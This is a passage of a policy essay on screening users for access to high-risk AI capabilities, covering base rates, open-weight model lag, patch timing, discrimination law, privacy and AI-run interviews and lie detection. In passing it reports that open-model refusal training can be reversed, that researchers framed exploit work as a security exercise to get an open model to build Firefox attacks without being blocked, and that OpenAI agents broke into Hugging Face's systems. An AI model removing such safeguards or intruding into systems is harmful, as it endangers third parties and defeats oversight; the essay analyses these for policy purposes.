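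Someone who fails the imagined screen has a one in 626 chance of being an attacker. The expected damage from admitting them is about $16,000, so the company should refuse. For someone who fails the test with a correlation of 0.32, the chance is only about one in 3,000 and the expected damage about $3,300, so the company should let them in anyway.

In practice a test gives a score, and the company can move the pass mark. The best pass mark is the score at which the expected damage from admitting one more person equals the benefit. The table shows the results of using this pass mark as the stakes rise. The strong test has the gap of 2.5 standard deviations that the imagined screen would need.

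| Damage one attacker would do | Strong test: honest people refused | Strong test: attackers stopped | Test with *r* = 0.32: honest people refused | Test with *r* = 0.32: attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3% | 72% | 0.3% | 2% |
| $100 million | 11% | 89% | 37% | 63% |
| $1 billion | 38% | 98% | 99.9% | Almost all |

As the potential harm rises, the company gradually becomes stricter if it uses the strong test, but with the weak one it goes from admitting nearly everyone to refusing nearly everyone, because the weak test's scores carry too little information to justify treating people very differently. At $1 billion, the company shouldn't offer the capability on the basis of the weak test. At $1 trillion, a plausible order of magnitude for a pandemic, even the strong test's best pass mark would turn away more than 99% of honest applicants.

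These cut-offs depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If attackers were ten times rarer, the damage would have to be ten times greater to justify the same pass mark. The benefit of giving a legitimate user access is uncertain too. Access for an engineer who would have found a flaw in hospital software is worth far more than $10,000, and refusing her could lead to harm.

The rule should also count only the harm that a refusal would prevent, which is very little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere next week.

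### What a refused attacker does next

Attackers who are screened out could use an open-weight model instead. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argues that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and that safeguards will at best force them to find their own computing power and accept results "slightly behind" those of the best closed models. Developers can't recall an open model after releasing it. They train these models to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the files can reverse that training, and uncensored versions of popular models are already widely available.

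In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate on tests of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a harder test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

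A second test suggests that the lag has stayed about the same since. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot released its model's weights in November. An attacker whom Anthropic refused in June could therefore have downloaded a comparable model five months later without an identity check. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit this danger by removing hacking data before it released the weights.

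Other measurements mostly agree. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber skills, slightly below the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview from April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

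For general ability, the lag looks shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 64 days when Moonshot released the weights and 93 days a month later, on 3 December, because the lag grows until the next good open model arrives. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. An attacker with a new problem might therefore find an open model less capable than its published scores suggest.

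Open models are also cheap. AISI compared the closed Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later that was about as good on the short tasks. On tasks that both could solve every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Attackers can also avoid buying expensive hardware, because companies rent out access to open models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less before.

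For hacking, then, refusing an attacker probably delays them by roughly four to seven months. Open-weight models also reduce the harm of a wrong refusal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Honest defenders who are refused can still use last spring's capabilities, but they may face attackers who have stolen or bought access to this autumn's.

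### What the months are worth

Supporters of restricted access reply that a few months are what defenders need, because getting the best model first lets them find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that vetted defenders had found in critical software by an early count. The paper comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making its own restrictions look worthwhile, but AISI also describes the lag as time to prepare.

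Once a software company permanently repairs a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use later. A short delay is therefore valuable even if the screen eventually fails, but its value depends on how quickly people install repairs. A hospital that installs an update within a month gets most of the benefit of a six-month delay, while one that takes a year gets none.

Many organisations are slow to patch flaws in their software. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams often have to test an update before installing it, in case it crashes something, and many updates require switching systems off for a while. The Next Web quotes a critic of open release who says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

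Publishing a fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals where the flaw was. Finding flaws this way used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recent security updates for the core of Windows, and the model built eight complete attacks that took over the machine. Each took less than six hours to build, according to Axios.

Open models can now do some of this too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model attacked all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October successfully, building web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than two days. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise,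 and none of the companies providing the model blocked it.

The experiment has limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 getting the Firefox attacks to work, and spending a similar amount on Google's Chrome produced no working attacks. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Still, defenders who use their head start to publish thousands of repairs need to deliver them quickly, or attackers can use the published repairs to find targets. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

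*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in autumn 2026 that people named "Black October". Emergency security teams were overstretched, which Lambert reads as a sign that the system was working, since more people were busy patching. That may be right, but it also suggests that the number of people available to fix flaws, and not just the number of flaws found, limits what a head start can achieve.

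A delay has different benefits in biology, because the human immune system can't be updated like software. To protect people against a new virus, someone has to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and persuade people to take it, and a few months is a short time for all of that. There is also no large set of existing weaknesses that biologists could find and permanently remove before attackers got the same model.

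Staying ahead of attackers also helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model than the attackers can keep finding flaws first, so a steady six-month lead has lasting value. In biology, the risk depends on whether the attacker's model is good enough to help make a dangerous pathogen. Once an open-weight model reaches that point, attackers can keep using it, no matter how much better the closed models become.

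Governments could still use the months to tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or improve outbreak detection, since a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice. Postponing a risk also has some value. If an available open model created a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, a six-month delay would give a one-time reduction in risk of about half a percentage point. For a pandemic that might kill millions, that would justify a good deal of inconvenience. But the delay may not be six months, because the estimates above come from tests of hacking and general ability, and AISI warns against applying its figures to anything else.

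## Who would be wrongly shut out?

The screen in the earlier hypothetical example turned away about 5,000 honest people to stop eight attackers. Those 5,000 would probably not be a random sample of honest applicants. For example, some selfie checks fail people with darker skin more often, and requiring a university email address shuts out people who aren't affiliated with a university.

### The four-fifths rule

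American employers have dealt with this problem for decades. Adverse impact means a markedly lower pass rate for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. Under hiring guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, regulators generally see evidence of adverse impact if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, publishes the guidelines.

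Suppose 90% of men and 70% of women pass a test. The women's pass rate is 0.78 times the men's, so the test would fail the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80. Regulators can still decide that the test has no adverse impact, for instance if only a few people took it. If a test does have adverse impact, the employer must show that it predicts job performance. If two tests do this about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

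The four-fifths rule works poorly for a screen that admits almost everyone. If 95% of one group pass, a second group's pass rate can fall to 76% before the ratio drops below four-fifths. At that point the company is refusing 5% of the first group and 24% of the second. Comparing refusal rates would be more informative for access screening.

A screen can be equally accurate for two groups and still refuse them at different rates. This can happen when wrongdoing is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a shop's test flags 80% of thieves and 10% of honest people in both groups, but 10% of the first group steal and 40% of the second do. The shop would refuse 17% of the first group and 38% of the second.

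That explanation hardly applies to attackers, because they are so rare. If one applicant in 10,000 from a group were an attacker, the imagined screen, which wrongly refuses 5% of honest people, would refuse 5.01% of the group. If attackers were ten times as common, it would refuse 5.08%. So if a company refuses 5% of applicants from one country and 15% from another, almost all of the difference comes from refusing more honest people.

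Two groups' average scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to attacks. A test could have the same validity coefficient in both groups while one scores half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because its members read some questions differently. A pass mark that excludes 5% of the higher-scoring group would then exclude about 13% of the lower-scoring one. A company that looked only at the validity coefficients would miss this disparity.

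### Integrity and personality tests

Integrity tests do fairly well on this measure. *Gender, age, and race differences on overt integrity tests* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 1998) compared the scores of 724,806 job applicants. It found trivial differences between white applicants and Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian applicants. Women scored higher than men, and people over 40 scored about the same as younger people. OPM, the US government's personnel office, reports few if any differences by sex or race, but says younger people tend to do worse. That might matter in cybersecurity, where some of the best researchers start as teenagers.

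Personality tests may be less even-handed when something is at stake. In *Gender and race differences on incentivized personality measures* (2025), 474 students at a Canadian university took a personality test, then retook it about a week later after reading a job advert. Whoever in each group of four best fitted the employer's criteria won $25. The gaps between men and women shrank on the second test. But hiring based on those scores would have failed the four-fifths rule for East Asian students and those from other minorities in half to two-thirds of the comparisons. These shares are imprecise because only about 110 of the students were white, spread over three versions of the advert. The hypothetical employer also picked the top scorers, whereas a company screening for access would refuse the bottom few.

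A test should also be compared with whatever a company would use instead. Autor and Scarborough studied what happened when an employer added a test to its informal screening of applicants. With the test, the employer hired better workers from both minority and non-minority applicants, and the racial mix of hires did not change. Scarborough worked for Unicru, a company that sold hiring tests, so he had an interest in the result. Still, reviewers who rely on hunches also shut people out, and companies rarely measure which applicants they reject this way.

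### Criminal records, debts and watchlists

Criminal records differ far more between groups than integrity scores do. The sociologist Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 8% of American adults had a felony conviction, against 33% of Black men. A company that refused everyone with a felony record would accept 92% of adults but only 67% of Black men, a ratio of 0.73. This comparison overstates the effect of race, since men of every race have more convictions than women, but the gap is large. Most of those convictions have nothing to do with computers or pathogens. Refusing only people with relevant convictions would exclude fewer people, although even a hacking conviction can be a poor guide to later conduct. Kevin Mitnick went to prison for hacking and later ran a respected security firm.

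Credit checks have a similar problem. The Federal Reserve told Congress in 2007 that the average Black borrower's credit score was at about the 26th percentile and the average white borrower's at the 54th. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly requires a credit check, but an employer's background check can include one. The biosecurity board found such checks almost useless for spotting insiders, so a company that used them would exclude people for very little gain in security.

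Watchlists mostly hurt people who share a name with someone on them. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on the government's list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names, and put similar alerts in the files of more than 8,000 people. Comparing dates of birth removes many of these errors, but it helps less when the list has no date of birth or when officials have spelled a foreign name in several ways.

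### Selfies

Error rates varied widely in a US government test of five commercial systems for checking identity remotely. According to Biometric Update, the best system wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users and the runner-up 14.3%, and each worked about equally well across groups. Another worked less well for people with darker skin, and the worst rejected 53.1% overall. Even the best system would wrongly reject about 10,500 of the 99,990 honest applicants in the earlier example, twice as many as the imagined screen refuses, though many could presumably pass on a second try.

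In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, found that most face-matching algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. Algorithms have improved since. In slides showing one developer's gains between 2017 and 2026, NIST warns of the risk of still using an old version. A company needs figures for the exact product it buys, because the 2019 results and the best current results may not apply to it.

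NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (tables dated March 2025) explains that wrong rejections depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, strong light can wash out a pale one, and a fixed camera catches very tall or short people at a bad angle. An applicant can often fix this by moving to a window. Wrong matches between two different people happen even with excellent photographs, and they can be more common for groups that were scarce in the algorithm's training pictures.

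Wrong matches can also exclude honest people if a company compares each new applicant with everyone it has banned. Suppose it has banned 100 people of the applicant's sex, age group and region, and the chance of a wrong match with each is 0.003%, the average rate NIST uses in its comparison. The applicant then has a 0.3% chance of matching at least one of them. If the algorithm wrongly matched people in the applicant's group ten times as often, the chance would be about 3%.

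Face recognition has already shut innocent people out of shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used it to look for suspected shoplifters. After wrong matches, staff confronted innocent customers, banned some of them, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Wrong matches were more common at stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Regulators barred the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years.

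### The wrong passport or no institution

A nationality rule shuts out every honest person in the excluded group, as the June 2026 directive did to foreign nationals. Even the best researchers in that group can do nothing to improve their applications. Sanctions or export controls sometimes require companies to apply such a rule.

Requiring an institutional affiliation is a less absolute barrier but probably affects more people. NTI warns that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Its own suggested checks could have this effect, since they include publications or conference attendance for riskier tools and documents from a funder for the riskiest. For example, a biologist in Kampala might leave a university to start a two-person company that makes malaria tests. If she uses a free email account,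 has published little since she left, and pays for the work from savings, she would have almost nothing to upload, even though these tools are meant to help people like her.

NTI's experts wanted flexible criteria for such cases, and one wanted a person rather than software to decide. NTI would let a reviewer accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. That would help the biologist, but an attacker can write a reasonable explanation too. NTI also suggests that a developer can ask users for less proof if it runs a tool on its own servers and monitors how people use it than if it lets them download the tool. This avoids some of the conflict between admitting legitimate users and keeping attackers out.

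Screening in cybersecurity could also shut out legitimate testers in poorer countries. Anthropic asks small testing firms to have at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and one certificate can cost more than $1,000. A London consultancy could easily afford that, but in a poorer country it could be several months' pay.

### How banks dropped whole groups of customers

Banks face heavy penalties for accepting a bad customer and almost none for refusing a good one. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion after US authorities found that drug cartels had laundered money through it. Many banks then more closely reviewed customers who needed expensive checks and brought in little profit. Some closed accounts by category instead of judging each customer, which the industry calls de-risking.

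Firms that send migrants' money home were among the first to suffer. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, a large money-transfer company that many Somali families relied on, that it would close its account. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, and the two later settled. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of the large international banks said they had cut back the accounts they keep for banks in other countries. Two-thirds of American charities that work abroad had trouble with their banks, according to a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and only about 6% had lost an account.

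Profitability also influenced these decisions, and the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that it was the main factor. But it is hard to separate from fear of regulators, because the cost of checking a customer helps make the customer unprofitable.

AI companies could easily end up doing the same. Suppose a company would earn $300 of profit a year from a freelance researcher in a country it considers risky, and a careful review costs $400. The company saves money by refusing everyone from that country, even if it believes nearly all of them are honest. The damage could be worse than in banking, because a charity that loses its account can try dozens of other banks, while only a few companies sell the most capable models.

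### Does discrimination law apply?

US hiring law probably doesn't cover access screening directly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and an applicant for Daybreak isn't applying for a job. It might apply indirectly if a security firm hired only people who had already passed an AI company's check, because the check would in effect become part of the firm's hiring process. A much older law protects the right to make contracts, presumably including subscriptions, regardless of race. But claimants under it have to prove intentional discrimination, so showing that a camera happened to fail people with darker faces would not be enough.

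Even in hiring, the federal government has been retreating since 2025 from rules on adverse impact, which lawyers call disparate impact. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes an executive order whose goal is to end such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC decided to stop investigating these cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money.

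The most sweeping step came in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that they pressure employers to make decisions by race. The opinion treats background checks and aptitude tests as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. In July, EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' workforce reports, which contain data on race and sex. According to NT Lakis, federal agencies' own hiring rules stopped referring to the guidelines on 31 July. In October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on criminal records.

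The guidelines themselves may also be withdrawn. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of them in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion can't repeal a statute. Crowell & Moring points out that workers can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex.

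The dispute is relevant to AI companies even if neither standard binds them. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose test has adverse impact needs evidence that the test works. The Justice Department's reading would require only a plausible connection between the test and a valid purpose. An AI company testing for malicious intent could not meet the 1978 standard, because it knows of too few attackers to produce the evidence. A company that wanted to treat applicants fairly would still have good reason to hold itself to that standard.

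European law goes further, because the EU's ban on indirect racial discrimination covers goods and services as well as jobs. A selfie check that often failed Black applicants could therefore be unlawful unless the company showed that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The ban doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human involvement and contest the result. It is debatable whether losing access to a model is significant enough for this right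 to apply. It probably is for a freelance tester whose income depends on the model, but probably not for a hobbyist.

The rule may still apply if a human approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same could be true of an identity supplier's fraud score. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. If the rule applies, OpenAI's refusal to explain its checks could be hard to defend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to use the contract exception. Only individuals have these rights, so a small company that fails a legitimacy check can't use them.

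### Surveillance in exchange for access

Honest people who pass the screening also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as giving security specialists Claude without its filters in exchange for closer monitoring. Their prompts may contain a client's unfixed security flaws, so the records would be valuable to a thief, as would the passports they submit. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos through a contractor. Many had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

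The trade is also uneven, since some organisations keep their exemptions from data retention, while a freelancer lacks the bargaining power to get one. Critics worry more broadly that if big companies and governments get the full model while everyone else gets a restricted one, those who are already powerful will gain another advantage, and the public won't be able to examine the capabilities that others are using. Requiring applicants to belong to an established institution adds to that advantage whenever the screening works as intended.

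Defenders of screening reply that without it, companies would realistically refuse everyone, because a company that believes one attacker could do a billion dollars of damage will not sell the capability to strangers. A freelancer who shows a passport and gets a Mythos model is better off than one who keeps her privacy and gets no access. This argument strongly supports having some check, but it is a much weaker defence of any particular requirement, since a company could delete passport images after verifying them, or offer small firms the same retention terms as large ones.

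### Reasons, appeals and published refusal rates

The easiest way to help people who are wrongly refused is to tell them why, and this need not help attackers much. A company can tell an applicant that her certificate has expired without revealing how its software detects forgeries, and an attacker with real documents learns little from being told that they were legible.

Appeals can correct mistakes about a particular person, such as confusing her with someone on a watchlist who has the same name. They work best if a different reviewer decides and can accept other kinds of evidence. The biologist in Kampala could offer a video call and the name of a hospital that uses her malaria tests. An appeal can't help when the company has correctly applied a flawed rule, such as one that excludes people by nationality. It also can't do much for someone who failed a test of character, because no document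 can prove that a person means no harm.

A company could manage the appeals. If half of the 5,000 people wrongly refused in the earlier example appealed, and each case took an hour, the reviews would occupy one or two people for a year. Nearly every appeal would come from an honest person, though some attackers would also appeal and a few might succeed.

Publishing refusal rates would reveal faults that individual appeals can't. A company already knows most applicants' nationality, age and sex from their passports, and could publish refusal rates for each, along with the size of the organisations it refuses. Race is harder to track because most passports don't record it, but a company could ask volunteers of different races to test the selfie check. It should report each step separately, because if the selfie check shuts out one group and a questionnaire shuts out another, the two groups'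 overall refusal rates can look similar.

Such figures would still leave out people who never apply. The 1978 guidelines let regulators consider whether an employer has discouraged some groups from applying, and an AI company could check whether it has done the same. The public catalogue of software flaws credits many of the people who find them. If researchers in one country earned 5% of those credits but made up only 1% of applicants, the company would have good reason to ask them why so few had applied.

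## Could an AI system do the screening?

Checking every applicant, explaining refusals and hearing appeals takes a lot of reviewers, and an AI company could reduce the number it needs by using its own models. A model could interview applicants, read their records and past conversations, or judge each request as it arrives. Like a human interviewer, it may be much better at exposing impostors than at judging intentions.

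### Who has proposed what

The idea of an AI interviewer comes from hiring, where firms already use models to question applicants by voice, video or text. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly requires an AI interview for access to dangerous capabilities.

Reading an applicant's history is closer to what AI companies have considered. Shah and colleagues' plan includes a review of past queries, and they compare this kind of vetting to the way banks may examine a customer's past transactions by hand. A model could read the histories of thousands of applicants.

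A more informal proposal would have a chatbot keep hidden trust scores for each user, with a separate score for each subject, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. Every score would start at zero. It would fall if the user admitted deceiving the chatbot and recover after a period of harmless use. A user with a low score could appeal to a human. The proposal is mainly about protecting people in distress, and its author acknowledges that a user could easily fake personal growth. An attacker could also build up a good score by asking for cooking recipes for a few months.

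*Beyond age gates* proposes a short test for people who want the more intimate features of AI companions, such as erotic role-play. The test would measure abilities such as impulse control, rather than ask users how mature they are, and would include checks for people trying to game it. A post by its author, *AI Companions and Behavioral Screening*, adds that access should go up or down as a user's behaviour changes. The framework has no results yet. Its test would be harder to fake than a screen for attackers, because a malicious person can pretend to be kind more easily than someone with poor impulse control can fake good control on a timed task.

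Wybitul's proposal is the one aimed most directly at dangerous capabilities. Software sorts a model's answers by risk and releases the riskiest only to users with matching credentials. Whoever issues the credentials, not the software, screens the users.

### The case for using a model

The simplest argument for AI screening is its low cost. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) estimates that a short job interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03 with an AI voice agent and between $2.48 and $6.37 with a human recruiter, depending on local wages. Even at the higher AI price, interviewing all 100,000 applicants in the earlier example would cost about $300,000, which is little for a company that sells frontier models.

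A model can also ask everyone about the same topics, at any hour, and still follow up on what each person says. Rumours spread about a fixed questionnaire, as they did at the American retailer, but a model can write new questions for every applicant.

A more interesting argument for AI screening is that a model could review private records. Officials never read the letters from Bruce Ivins' therapists because the letters were long and hard to read. A model could probably have read them in seconds and flagged one page for an official. In principle, it could also read records that nobody at the company ever sees and report only whether the case needs a closer look.

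SecureDNA is a partial precedent for private screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a design that keeps customers' sequences private and reports its performance on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. But SecureDNA compares each order with a database of known hazards, and no comparable database exists of what attackers say in therapy. The result of a private screening can also reveal private information. If a company refuses a woman access just after a model has read her medical file, anyone who hears of the refusal can guess that the file contained something bad.

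### AI interviewers in hiring

The largest test of AI interviewers is Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with a recruitment firm in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs and randomised the 67,056 eligible ones. Most applicants got an AI voice agent, some got a human recruiter, and the rest could choose. Both interviewers followed the same guide, and the voice agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning, and a human recruiter always made the hiring decision.

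| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Interviews that counted as comprehensive | 42% | 39% |
| Surveyed applicants who felt discriminated against because of their gender | 3.30% | 5.98% |
| Median time from interview to offer, for remote applicants who started work | 6.69 days | 2.58 days |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be lower quality. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the study.

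These are good results for a call centre, but an attacker would count as a success on all the hiring measures, because he would want the access, accept it at once and keep it for at least a month.

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is more useful to AI companies because it tested whether an AI interview helps recruiters find people who really have the skills they claim. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report, and others saw only the CV and an automated CV score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen whom. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The sample was small, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The second experiment found a gain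 of 20 points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the gain could be due to chance.

The reports seem to have helped partly because they exposed exaggeration. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of such judgements. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company whose platform ran the interviews, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

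The interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, and about 75% of the people invited never completed one. Aka and colleagues also describe *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. When applicants had to record an interview for an AI to assess, about 53% fewer continued, and the requirement deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most.

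Attackers would presumably be more patient than honest applicants. If 75% of honest applicants gave up and all ten attackers stayed, the share of attackers would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,500 before the company had judged anyone. People who need a model for their work may tolerate a longer interview than job-seekers who can apply elsewhere, but a long interview would still drive away some of the users a company most wants.

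### Personality from words and faces

A company could go further and have a model score an applicant's character from the transcript. This might be harder to fake than a questionnaire, because applicants don't know which remarks will count.

Models can infer something about personality from ordinary speech. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's daily video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The models' average scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by other people. The scores also predicted some daily behaviours and mental-health outcomes. The study covered just over 160 people and, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, didn't test whether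 the results differed by age, gender or race.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reported much weaker results from 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. The scores were mostly stable when the researchers repeated the test, but none correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at more than 0.27. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't make them more accurate. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, which may partly explain the low correlations. Even so, a model can give someone the same wrong score every time. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* found substantial instability in two older commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal.

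Much of this research treats people's own questionnaire answers as the truth. A model that matched those answers perfectly would only reproduce the questionnaire, and real models fall well short of that. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a system that used more than 3 million job interview transcripts to infer HEXACO traits and reached an average correlation of 0.37 with questionnaire answers. If a questionnaire correlates with misconduct at 0.32, and the model picks up nothing relevant beyond what the questionnaire measures, the model's score would correlate with misconduct at 0.37 × 0.32, or about 0.12.

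A conversation might contain useful signs that a questionnaire misses. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, tested this with a chatbot that interviewed 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had behaved at work. Two kinds of software scored the answers for five traits. The researchers then checked whether the scores helped predict misconduct that people admitted, such as ignoring someone at work, beyond what a personality questionnaire predicted. The scores helped in two of the 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The interviews produced little text to score, since people typed an average of 48 words per answer, compared with 166 in earlier interviews with humans.

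Better models might extract more, but they may need training on the right examples. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that scores matched people's ratings of themselves more closely when researchers trained the model for the task. Large models without this training did worst. A company would need interviews with many attackers to train a model to recognise them.

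An AI company that asks applicants for a selfie could try to judge their character from it. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) used data on 96,000 business-school graduates and found that personality inferred from photographs predicted pay and careers about as well as race or attractiveness did. With a sample that large, chance is an unlikely explanation. But employers may pay people differently because of how they look, in which case a face can predict someone's salary without revealing anything about their character. The study also didn't test whether the inferred personalities predicted misconduct, and people refused access because of their faces would have good reason to sue.

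### Can a model spot a lie?

Language models have been poor lie detectors so far. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were telling the truth. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that the AI was generally much less accurate than people and more likely to judge that someone was lying.

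A screener with 57.7% accuracy would wrongly suspect about 42,000 of the 100,000 applicants and catch about six of the ten attackers. Picking the same number of people at random would catch about four. Researchers at the University of Würzburg have warned that more frequent accusations of lying would spread mistrust.

Other models have erred in the opposite direction. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock) found that models judged between 67% and 99% of messages to be true, depending on the prompt. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less likely than other models to judge that someone was telling the truth, but still more likely than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truths but bad at recognising lies. A company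 that replaced one model with another could therefore go from suspecting nearly everyone to believing nearly everyone without changing its policy.

These models are old now, and newer ones may do better. Machines can also do well in a narrow setting with known answers. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used *Golden Balls*, a television show in which two contestants talk and then secretly choose whether to split a prize or try to steal it. Viewers had limited ability to predict the contestants' choices, and algorithms did better. But each episode reveals who stole, while an AI company may never find out what most of its applicants intended.

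### Guessing a user's age

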